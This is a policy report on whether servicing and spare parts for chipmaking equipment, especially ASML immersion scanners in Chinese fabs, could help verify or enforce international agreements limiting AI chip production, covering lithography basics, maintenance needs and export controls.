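# Servicing and Spare Parts for Chipmaking Equipment as a Means of Verifying AI Agreements

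## What is being proposed, and what must one know about chipmaking to judge it?

The most capable AI systems run on AI chips, which are processors designed for training or running large AI models and usually sold with fast memory in the same package. Factories called fabs make these chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The machines in the fabs come mainly from a few vendors: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The vendors' engineers install the machines and continue to calibrate and repair them long after the sale. The vendors also supply spare parts and write software updates.

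Equipment makers supply parts and servicing on a large scale. Applied Materials (2019) reported that it had more than 40,000 machines in production at customers' sites and that its service arm delivered over 30,000 orders a week. Chinese fabs also depend on equipment makers for servicing. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that the lithography machines behind China's best chips need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does the work on site. In July 2024 ASML's finance chief confirmed that the company still had staff inside its Chinese customers' fabs, according to the market-research firm TrendForce.

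If a country signs an agreement limiting how many AI chips it makes or what it uses them for, its fabs will still need foreign engineers and parts. Those visits and deliveries could provide evidence of whether the country is complying, and other governments could stop them if it isn't.

Chips are attractive to monitor because few places can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that tracking chips and their supply chain is more promising than searching for secret data centres. A secret chip plant is even harder to hide than a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police AI agreements, concludes that plants for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build covertly.

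Because fabs depend on equipment vendors for service and parts, the parties to an agreement could use vendors to learn what fabs are doing. An engineer on site can see which machines are running, and orders for parts give a rough idea of how heavily the fab uses them. It is much less clear whether any of this shows what the fab is making, since the same lithography machine can print phone processors in the morning and AI chips in the afternoon. A vendor also doesn't get this information about machines it doesn't service.

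Withholding service and parts to stop a violator's production is a different use, and judging it requires different evidence. If vendors stopped visiting and shipping parts, output would fall as parts wore out and machines drifted out of calibration. How fast it fell would depend on the fab's stock of parts, the skill of its own technicians, and whether domestic firms could replace the vendors. Production of many other chips would fall too, since the same machines make them.

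Service could also be offered as a reward to a government that admits inspectors to its fabs. It would get dependable maintenance, and perhaps better terms than it has now. This would work only if the government believed that service would continue if it complied and stop if it didn't.

These uses conflict. Once vendors leave a fab, they can no longer observe what happens there. A country that expects to lose service will also train its own technicians and stockpile spare parts, which makes the threat weaker and the reward less valuable. Evidence that a cut-off would hurt therefore doesn't show that the country's dependence on vendors would help an agreement.

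### From wafer to AI chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, which a fab builds by repeating one cycle many times. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, Li's introduction on ASML's website, describes the cycle. A deposition machine lays a thin film of material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects a shrunken image of a pattern onto the resist. Developing washes away part of the resist and leaves a stencil, and an etching machine uses gases or chemical baths to remove the material left bare by the stencil. At some layers the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which makes transistors possible. The fab then removes the remaining resist and starts the cycle again.

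According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, modern chips can have up to 100 layers, all aligned to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the process can take up to four months from design to mass production. Fabs therefore use inspection machines during production to look for defects and check that lines have the right width and each layer is aligned with the one below. Without these machines, a fab might discover a mistake only after weeks of further work on a ruined wafer.

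Estimates of the number of steps in making a chip run from hundreds to thousands, depending on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Losing one input can halt output even when everything else is available. A fab with perfect scanners but no working etching machines produces nothing, so ASML, which makes scanners, is not the only vendor whose engineers matter, although public argument about chip controls is mostly about scanners.

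Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. The rest is fairly simple for an ordinary chip, whose die goes onto a base that connects it to other components. In an AI chip, the logic die, which does the calculating, must also sit right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that can supply data fast enough, and joining them takes a demanding process called advanced packaging. The memory is made in separate fabs. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market for it, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. A limit on AI chips could therefore apply at the logic fab, the memory fab or the packaging plant. The American Enterprise Institute report describes all three as bottlenecks for China and logic as the hardest to replicate.

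### Deep and extreme ultraviolet light

What a scanner can print depends mostly on its light. The rule, known as the Rayleigh criterion, is short, and ASML gives it as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

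Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners of the more advanced sort use light of 193 nanometres. In air their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer and takes the aperture to 1.35, as ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners have a smaller aperture but use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the shorter wavelength far outweighs the loss. Putting these values into the formula, with k1 at its limit, gives the following:

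| Type of scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest line in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | 1 at most | 48 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Newest EUV ("High NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Working fabs do somewhat worse than this, but the gap between the two kinds of light is real and large.

An EUV machine produces its light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. Nearly every material absorbs this light, so the machine steers it in a vacuum, using mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. ASML is the only maker, and the Dutch government has barred exports to China since 2019. US officials have nonetheless confronted ASML with concerns that one machine may have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report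 cited in *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026).

China has about 343 immersion scanners from ASML, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein, estimates 350. China has also begun mass-producing its own immersion scanners, with deliveries planned for 2026, if the single source behind The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) is right. Even if these scanners work, advanced fabs may not adopt them. @lithos_graphein rates the immersion scanners of the Japanese firm Nikon as good as ASML's but says that even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs.

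### Getting 7-nanometre chips out of older scanners

Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a length, such as 7 nanometres, that no longer corresponds to any particular feature on the chip. But a 7-nanometre-class chip still needs lines much finer than the 36 nanometres that an immersion scanner can print in a single exposure. Chipmakers get around this limit with multi-patterning, which forms the pattern in several steps.

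The simplest way is to split a crowded pattern across two or more masks (the plates that carry the pattern), each with more room between its lines, and to print and etch their patterns one after another in the same layer. *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, a trade-press article published by Semiconductor Engineering around 2019, reports that the critical metal layers of a 7-nanometre chip take three exposures with immersion and one with EUV. In the same article, an ASML manager put the number of immersion exposures at six to eight for 5-nanometre chips and called that unworkable.

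Fabs can also multiply lines without printing again. The scanner prints a set of widely spaced ridges, a deposition machine coats their sides with a thin film, and etching removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating the coating and etching on these walls gives four lines for every original ridge. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* describes the full process as taking one exposure and two depositions.

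China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, relies heavily on this technique. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest 7-nanometre-class process and examined cross-sections under an electron microscope. The transistors' fins are 32 nanometres apart, which fits a pattern printed every 128 nanometres and then divided by four. SMIC packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC gets from a comparable process that uses EUV. The technique requires extra masks, gives layers more chances to misalign and raises the cost per chip. The phone performs about as well as leading Android models of three years earlier. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, by James, points out that TSMC and Intel also made 7-nanometre products without EUV, though production is slower that way and probably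 wastes more chips.

The American Enterprise Institute report estimates the penalty for AI chips. A 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need double or quadruple patterning on immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. At 5 nanometres, they report, SMIC's process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and as few as 20 per cent of the chips may work. They estimate that one immersion scanner running without stopping could make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year, enough for about 24,000 finished wafers at around 100 passes each.

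This affects servicing because a fab without EUV needs more hours from each scanner and relies more on its deposition, etching and measuring machines. Each additional exposure also reduces its tolerance for misalignment. Good calibration should therefore matter more to SMIC than to a fab that can print the same layer in a single exposure.

### Export control and verification

Nearly everything known about withholding chipmaking technology comes from export controls, so this section needs a few legal terms. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product, or provide a controlled service, to a particular customer abroad. The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign companies and other bodies that exporters need a licence to supply with goods covered by US export rules. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology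 or software. The US government might use this rule to claim authority over a Dutch scanner, which contains American parts such as a light source from the Californian firm Cymer.

A licence requirement differs from a ban because the government can still approve exports. Since September 2024, for instance, ASML has needed Dutch licences to export two of its older immersion models.

The US-led controls are meant to deny a rival a technology and do not depend on the rival's consent. The stated goal in the American Enterprise Institute report is for the United States and its allies to remain the only reliable producers of the highest-performing chips. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and restrict the servicing of those already there. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister,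 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill goes "far, far too far". The allies disagree about how much to deny China, but neither side in that dispute is offering China a deal.

Verification depends on an agreement. Scher and Thiergart define it as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They conclude that it requires some participation from the countries being monitored. Those countries have to let inspectors in, and both sides must continue to prefer the agreement to having none. By contrast, a government can maintain an export control for as long as it likes, even if the target objects.

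Fabs behave differently under denial than under an agreement, and this affects how far the evidence can be trusted. A fab facing denial has good reason to hoard parts, conceal what it makes and find replacements for its vendors. According to Huxiu, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that a ban on servicing would push China to build its own maintenance operation and permanently end the West's influence. He has sales to protect, but the mechanism is plausible. A fab under an agreement it wants to keep has less reason to do these things, though a cautious government might still prepare in case the agreement fails.

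Export controls overlap with the verification of agreements, because someone has to check where the chips went, who has them and how they are being used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out ways to do this and suggest that they could also help monitor future international agreements. Controls also limit the number of governments whose cooperation an agreement would need, which Scher and Thiergart count as an advantage. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. That advice comes late for China, which already has hundreds of immersion scanners, and each new restriction gives it another reason to learn to run them without outside help.

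## Why do chipmaking machines still need their makers after installation?

Most of the work vendors do for a fab is replacing worn parts and correcting drift, and it continues for as long as the machine runs, which can be decades. About 95 per cent of the machines ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report.

ASML introduced the PAS 5500 scanner in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines still run, mostly making simpler chips for products such as cars. About ten years ago ASML started a programme to keep them going until at least 2035, because some of the electronics had become obsolete, suppliers were withdrawing support, and the engineers who knew the machine were retiring. ASML has had to redesign critical electronic components, recover lost documentation and even reverse-engineer parts of its own machine.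 A customer without the drawings or the supplier contacts would presumably find this harder. But the PAS 5500 also shows that a scanner can keep running after its original parts are no longer supplied, if someone competent is willing to remake them.

### Inside an immersion scanner

An immersion scanner needs most of its maintenance because it has to be both fast and precise. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists one common model at 330 wafers an hour and says layers printed on different machines of this type line up to within 2.5 nanometres. The newest immersion scanners can expose more than 6,000 wafers a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. At that pace parts wear quickly, and errors of a few nanometres can ruin chips.

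The light comes from an excimer laser. It sends an electrical discharge through a chamber containing argon, fluorine and neon, and the short-lived molecules that form give off 193-nanometre light as they break apart. Each pulse erodes the electrodes slightly, and the fluorine reacts with the metal around it. Technicians therefore refresh the gas regularly and eventually replace the chamber. How long the chamber lasts depends on how many pulses it fires, so a fab that uses multi-patterning to expose a layer three times, where an EUV fab exposes it once, puts more wear on its lasers for each finished wafer.

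A single machine also depends on several companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, says that an ASML engineer replaces an exhausted laser but that the laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. Stopping ASML's visits would not necessarily stop laser deliveries. A government trying to cut off a fab completely would need to control both the visits and the deliveries, and so would an agreement that made supplies conditional on compliance.

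The laser's light passes through the mask and then through the projection lens, a tall column of precisely shaped glass elements. The glass absorbs a little of the light, warms up and changes shape, which shifts the image. The scanner measures these changes and corrects for them as it runs. Over the years the ultraviolet light also alters the glass itself, but a lens normally lasts far longer than a laser chamber, so routine servicing consists of recalibration. For a replacement lens, ASML would depend on Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that investigates China's ruling party, quotes ASML's warning to investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" without Zeiss.

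Two stages beneath the lens carry wafers. The scanner measures the wafer on one stage while it exposes the wafer on the other, and magnetic motors move both stages at high speed. Each wafer rests on a surface covered with tiny pins. The pins wear down and collect dirt, and a single particle trapped under a wafer can lift it enough to put that spot out of focus. Engineers clean the surface, replace it when it wears, and recalibrate the sensors that track each stage's position.

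A component called the immersion hood supplies the water between the lens and the moving wafer and removes it before it can escape. A bubble or stray droplet can leave a defect in the pattern, so worn seals and dirty surfaces matter even when the machine seems to be running normally. Sensors find alignment marks on the wafer and map its height. Their readings drift with temperature and age, so engineers correct them against known references.

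ASML's *Strategic report* says that the company's scanners could not print the smallest features without its control software. Separate measuring machines check the printed patterns, and the software uses the results to calculate corrections for each exposure. These corrections can hide wear in a part until the error grows too large or too irregular to correct. Someone then has to find the cause, which may be in the laser, the lens, the stage or the measuring machine, and this may take more skill than replacing the part.

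### EUV light sources

EUV scanners also have stages, sensors and software, but they put much more stress on the light source. A droplet generator forces molten tin through a fine nozzle. At 50,000 droplets a second, it would produce more than four billion in a day of continuous running. A powerful carbon dioxide laser, called the drive laser, hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet, then a strong one turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that it emits the 13.5-nanometre light. The nozzle can clog and the tin runs out, so engineers have to service or replace the generator.

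The collector, a large curved mirror, gathers the light and sends it into the scanner. Some of the vaporised tin lands on the mirror. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber carries much of the tin away, but the mirror still gradually reflects less light. Each exposure takes longer, so the scanner processes fewer wafers. Eventually engineers swap the collector for a clean one. Zeiss makes the collectors and the scanner's other mirrors, and the German firm Trumpf makes the drive laser.

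Some of the vendor's work on an installed EUV machine is closer to finishing its development than to repairing it. In 2025 ASML completed upgrades that brought NXE:3800E scanners already in customers' fabs to their full specification of 220 wafers an hour. A customer that had lost contact with ASML before then would still have had a working scanner, but a slower one than it expected.

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that having a smuggled EUV scanner would not by itself enable China to maintain it. They think the scanner could speed up work on individual components but couldn't transfer ASML's experience of making thousands of interdependent processes work together, or its relationships with suppliers. Small deviations in temperature, vibration, contamination or alignment are enough to reduce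 the share of working chips. The paper is mainly about copying the machine, which is harder than running it, but maintenance requires some of the same knowledge.

### Etching and deposition

Etching and deposition machines are mechanically simpler than scanners, but the chemistry inside damages them. In many of them, radio-frequency power turns a gas into a plasma that reacts with the wafer. In an etching machine, the plasma also erodes the chamber walls and the ring around the wafer's edge. In a deposition machine, film builds up on the chamber as well as the wafer and can flake off as dust. Fabs therefore regularly clean the chambers and replace their inner parts. Corrosive gases and powders also gradually damage the vacuum pumps that remove them from the chamber. Power supplies can fail, or their output can drift and change how fast the machine etches.

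The table sets out the main items for all these machines.

| Machine and part | What wears or drifts | What determines the timing | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion: excimer laser | Electrodes, gas, windows | Pulses fired | Cymer (US), Gigaphoton (Japan) |
| Immersion: lens | Focus shifts with heat; glass slowly ages | Constant correction, periodic calibration | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Immersion: wafer stages | Supporting pins, cables, position readings | Wafers handled, measured drift | ASML (Netherlands) and suppliers |
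| Immersion: water system | Seals, filters, hood surfaces | Running hours, defects found | ASML and suppliers |
| Immersion: sensors and software | Readings drift; settings no longer suit the process | Calibration checks, process changes | ASML and suppliers |
| EUV: droplet generator | Nozzle clogs, tin runs out | Droplets fired | ASML and its subsidiary Cymer (US) |
| EUV: drive laser | Optics and power components | Running hours, loss of power | Trumpf (Germany) |
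| EUV: collector | Tin and damage reduce reflection | Measured reflectivity | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Etching and deposition: chamber parts | Plasma erodes them; film builds up | Hours of plasma, wafers processed | Lam, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Etching and deposition: pumps | Corrosion, powder, bearings | Running hours, condition | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan) |
| Etching and deposition: power supplies | Components fail, output drifts | Failure, calibration checks | Advanced Energy, MKS (US) |
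| Etching and deposition: gases | Production uses them up | Wafers processed | Chemical suppliers in several countries |

Most of these intervals depend on use, so a single figure in months would be misleading. Huxiu reports that spare parts for light sources, lenses and wafer stages have definite replacement cycles, but does not give their lengths. A scanner that runs around the clock will wear out a laser chamber well before one that is idle half the time. Estimating how long a stock of parts would last therefore requires knowing how heavily the fab uses its machines, as well as how many parts it has.

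### Visits every six months, or engineers on site every day?

The American Enterprise Institute report says that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. ChinaTalk, by contrast, describes servicing as constant, with full-time ASML and Tokyo Electron staff stationed at fabs to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance.

The six-month figure is weakly supported. The American Enterprise Institute report takes it from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The commentary attributes it to one unnamed expert in semiconductor manufacturing, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Both think tanks favour cutting off service, although that doesn't make the figure wrong. ChinaTalk's account, which draws on interviews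 with people in government and the chip industry, fits better with what ASML has confirmed about its staff working inside Chinese fabs.

The two accounts are compatible if they describe different kinds of work. Engineers at the fab would handle daily faults and routine replacements, while specialists would come about twice a year for jobs that need rarer skills or equipment. ChinaTalk gives some support for this reading, reporting that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers in China, but that ASML may send people from the Netherlands or elsewhere for some specialised maintenance. ASML's *Strategic report* describes an engineer in Arizona who provides "second-line" support for EUV machines, which usually means handling problems the first engineers on the scene could not solve.

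Some preventive maintenance does not follow a fixed schedule. ASML reports that its support engineers use AI in the field to diagnose machines, which can make preventive maintenance more efficient. An engineer who can see how much a part has deteriorated may replace it earlier or later than scheduled.

The difference between these accounts matters a great deal for verification. ASML says turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months. Some batches take less, so a fab could start and finish one between two half-yearly visits without any outside engineer seeing it. Staff who came in every day would have many more chances to notice something unusual, though what they could learn about the chips is a separate question. A government trying to deny technology to others would value the daily visits mainly because stopping them would disrupt production.

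### What waiting for a part costs

Engineers use availability to measure how much of the time a machine is ready to work. In its simplest form, it is

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

where both times are averages. Suppose a scanner runs for 500 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 500/510, or 98 per cent. These are made-up inputs, but the result is realistic: ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives a worldwide uptime of more than 97 per cent for a scanner of the series that makes up most of China's immersion fleet.

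If waiting for parts stretches the average repair to 200 hours, availability falls to 500/700, or 71 per cent, even though the scanner breaks down no more often and the engineers are just as skilled. The American Enterprise Institute report puts the theoretical maximum for one immersion scanner at 2.4 million wafer passes a year. At that rate, the drop from 98 to 71 per cent would mean about 640,000 fewer passes a year, or about 6,400 fewer finished wafers if each needs around 100 passes.

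Long delays to a few repairs can lower availability just as much. If nine failures in ten still take 10 hours to fix, but the tenth requires a foreign part that arrives after 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks), the average repair takes 209 hours and availability is again about 71 per cent. So a fab whose own technicians can fix nine faults in ten may still lose more than a quarter of its scanner time if it can't get the part for the tenth. The fab can reduce this loss by stocking spare parts, but it has to guess which part it will need.

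The formula counts a scanner as available whenever it can run, even if the layers it prints no longer line up well enough for AI chips. Production could therefore look normal for a while even as the share of working chips fell. Multi-patterning makes this more likely because it leaves less room for misalignment. A fab might respond by using its best-calibrated scanners for the most critical layers and the others for simpler work. The number of machines running would then be a poor guide to how many advanced chips the fab could make.

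### What is hardest to replace?

Vendors' service engineers look easier to replace than the debate about withdrawing them suggests. Most of the people who service foreign machines in Chinese fabs are Chinese, as ChinaTalk points out, and some work for local subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left the country, these engineers would stay, and Chinese fabs could hire them, probably at higher salaries. But the engineers would lose access to the vendor's drawings, diagnostic tools and more experienced colleagues. Huxiu says that Chinese fabs can already do some daily maintenance but still rely heavily on the original makers to calibrate core modules, diagnose difficult faults and repair or replace components.

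ChinaTalk judges that parts are the greater difficulty, and the structure of the supply chain supports this. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, which make most of its machines' parts and modules. Other companies could copy some of these parts, but others, such as Zeiss optics, require manufacturing skills that China's toolmakers lack. The House Select Committee says that the shortage of high-quality optics has pushed those toolmakers towards unusual and less efficient designs. How often a part fails also matters, as well as how hard it is to make. Chinese firms may be unable to make a Zeiss lens, but a fab could run for years without needing a new one. A busy fab will regularly need new laser chambers, though these are easier to make.

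Many spare parts are repaired rather than new. ASML reports that in 2025 it reused 90 per cent of the parts returned from customers and its own factory. A fab therefore depends on someone to repair its broken parts, and a stockpile of new ones would not replace the whole service. The House Select Committee notes that one of the seven repair centres ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China, and cites news reports that the Beijing site is undergoing significant upgrades. If ASML withdrew, the building and its staff would remain, but the centre might not get the components it needs.

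A machine stops almost at once without consumables such as process gases, but gases are less specialised and often have several suppliers and many other customers. The exceptions are materials that a fab has tested and approved for one demanding step, where changing supplier could mean weeks of adjustment. Rings and other chamber parts are an intermediate case. Fabs use them up in quantity, and third parties can copy many of them, but a poor copy may shed particles or alter the plasma.

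By contrast, a fab that stops receiving software updates can normally keep using the version it has, and may lose little at first. Over time it misses fixes for faults, support for new processes and upgrades to the machine. These upgrades can be substantial. ASML says it can bring any scanner in its NXT series up to its latest technology. The fab could also be unable to make replacement electronics work with old software, a problem that ASML itself has to solve for the PAS 5500.

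Both vendors and chipmakers have process knowledge that is hard to acquire. SMIC's engineers learned much of what they know about their own multi-patterning process by running it. The vendor knows how its machine behaves across hundreds of customers' fabs and which small symptom usually precedes which failure. A fab with many of the machines can build up the same experience, but partly by making mistakes on wafers it wanted to sell.

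For keeping existing scanners running, specialised spare parts are probably the hardest thing to replace, followed by the expertise to diagnose unusual faults. For building new scanners, expertise would be harder to replace than parts, because a toolmaker can't buy ASML's experience of integrating them. ChinaTalk similarly distinguishes between types of machine, putting Chinese etching and deposition equipment at or near the standard that advanced chips require and regarding lithography as the serious gap.

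This ranking is a problem for an agreement because the skilled labour that brings outsiders into the fab, where they might observe something, is also fairly easy for the fab to replace. Specialised parts are much harder to replace, but a courier can deliver them. Dependence on parts would therefore let foreign governments withhold them, but would not by itself let those governments observe production.

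### Who sells the machines, and what servicing earns

The five largest vendors (ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron) account for an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and ASML for about 83 per cent of lithography, according to the House Select Committee. The American Enterprise Institute report puts ASML's share of immersion scanner shipments at 90 per cent, and its share of EUV is 100 per cent. Lithography is more concentrated than the rest of the market because the other four vendors compete with one another in several kinds of machine.

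Chinese customers spent $38 billion on these five companies' products and services in the 2024 financial year, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of the companies' total revenue. China's own equipment makers had only 14 per cent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020, and their gains were mainly outside lithography. The committee wants much tighter controls and has an interest in showing that China relies on foreign equipment, but it drew most of its sales figures from records that the five companies supplied.

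Servicing and upgrades bring in a large part of ASML's income. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML's sales from machines already installed rose 26 per cent in 2025, to €8.2 billion. That was a quarter of its total sales of €32.7 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, these sales were €3.29 billion, according to Huxiu, or 28 per cent of the quarter's total.

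The €8.2 billion includes both service and "field options", which are upgrades sold for machines already in use (ASML, 2025). *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth in 2025 mainly to customers having more machines in their fabs. For the third quarter of 2026, by contrast, ASML's chief executive singled out upgrades as surprisingly strong, according to trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). A fab can postpone an upgrade more easily than a repair, so the total overstates what customers must spend to keep their machines working.

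Servicing machines in China also brings in less than some accounts suggest. ChinaTalk says it provides as much as 25 per cent of an allied vendor's income. That can't be right for ASML, since servicing and upgrades worldwide made up about 25 per cent of its sales in 2025. According to Huxiu, Bank of America has estimated that ASML would lose 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue if it could neither sell immersion scanners to China nor service them, and servicing would be only part of that loss.

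Even so, ASML has a strong commercial reason to remain in its customers' fabs. This leads the company to oppose any export control that bans servicing. It would also give ASML a reason to help sustain an agreement that required continued access, though it might make the company reluctant to report a good customer for breaking the rules.

### How many machines China has

The figure of about 343 ASML immersion scanners in China, mentioned earlier, is an estimate of total deliveries up to early 2026. Huxiu takes it from a report it does not name and cautions that it does not show how many of the machines still work. The breakdown is as follows:

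| Model | Estimated number delivered |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 |
| NXT:1970i and older | 45 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2100i | 6 |
| Total | 343 |

Almost four-fifths of the fleet belongs to one series. A fab with many similar machines can share technicians and spare parts among them, which should make it easier to run the machines without ASML's help. The similarity also makes the fleet easier for ASML to support, and a fault or shortage that affects one machine may affect many others.

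Much of the fleet is also young. The House Select Committee found that China bought 26 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. From that last share, the American Enterprise Institute report calculates that China received about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2024, which is more than a quarter of China's estimated total. Long-lived parts in many of these scanners will not yet have worn out, so the present rate of repairs may understate what China's fabs will need in a few years.

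A much larger figure, 1,400, sometimes appears in the same discussions. It comes from an interview with Shen Bo, the head of ASML's business in China, reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*. He was counting DUV lithography machines of every sort, including many older scanners that work without water, together with metrology machines, which only measure the printed patterns. The 600 in the article's headline is also unreliable, because an editor's note calls the sentence it is based on a mistranslation.

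The count of 343 immersion scanners is the more useful starting point for AI chips, since these are the scanners that can print 7-nanometre-class layers by multi-patterning. But it is far too low as a measure of how much servicing takes place in China. Every AI chip also passes through etching, deposition and measuring machines, and some of its less demanding layers can be printed on simpler scanners. An inspector who tracked only the immersion scanners would know where the finest patterns were printed but would miss most of the equipment that needs foreign parts.

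### Fabs outside China

Fabs outside China also depend on these companies. The House Select Committee names TSMC in Taiwan and the US-based GlobalFoundries alongside SMIC as fabs that buy equipment from the five vendors, and says that chipmakers also rely on the vendors for maintenance. It concludes that chipmakers could not keep their production lines competitive without a continuing relationship with the vendors. ASML has sites in Taiwan, South Korea and 12 US states, and in 2025 it formally opened a technical training academy in Phoenix, Arizona, where its engineers can learn to support the machines.

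Fabs that use EUV depend on ASML more than Chinese fabs do, because no other company supplies EUV scanners and the scanners' light sources need so much maintenance. These EUV fabs also make most of the world's AI chips. The House Select Committee cites estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output ranging from 200,000 to 800,000, and expects US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million in the United States that year.

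An agreement that limited AI chips everywhere could therefore use the same vendors in every major chipmaking country. The vendors' home governments would have more leverage than the governments of their customers, however. The United States can order Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to stop serving a Chinese fab, but it would have little reason to do the same to a fab in Arizona. Pressure on an American fab would have to come mainly from the Netherlands, through ASML, or from Japan, through Tokyo Electron. China has no vendor that is as important to American or Taiwanese production.

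## What have governments done to restrict servicing?

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted servicing at any fab in China that made advanced chips. BIS defined these as logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre class or finer, DRAM (the memory that goes into high-bandwidth stacks) at 18 nanometres or finer, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. Until then US controls had mostly dealt with one company at a time through the Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* recounts.

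A vendor now needed a US licence to send such a fab anything that US export law covers, including spare parts and unpublished repair manuals. US persons also needed a licence to service equipment in these fabs or to help ship equipment to them, even if the equipment contained nothing American. A "US person" is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone physically in the United States. BIS said it would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs.

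This affected foreign companies that employed Americans, and within days ASML told its US staff to stop supporting Chinese customers. But in October 2023, BIS exempted individual Americans working for companies based in allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan. An American employed by ASML could again repair a Dutch scanner in an advanced Chinese fab if Dutch rules allowed it, but one employed by Lam Research could not, because Lam itself is a US person. American-made parts stayed under US export controls whoever delivered them, so ASML would still need a US licence to install a laser part made in California.

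### Dutch and Japanese licences

Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, but focused them on machines. Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list from 23 July. The Dutch government required export licences from 1 September for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, for some deposition machines, and for software specially designed for them. Neither government copied the American rule on persons or banned all support for advanced fabs.

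Neither set of rules names China, and both require exporters to get a licence for many other destinations, although Japan makes the process much simpler for friendly countries. This could matter for an agreement that also bound fabs in Taiwan or the United States, since the Dutch government would already have legal authority over ASML's exports to them.

Export-control law has traditionally been lenient about maintenance. The Netherlands and Japan belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on goods with military uses. Its lists exempt the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine whose export a government has approved. This is sensible, since a government that approves a machine's sale presumably expects it to work. But a government that wants to stop servicing usually has to write a specific rule to do so.

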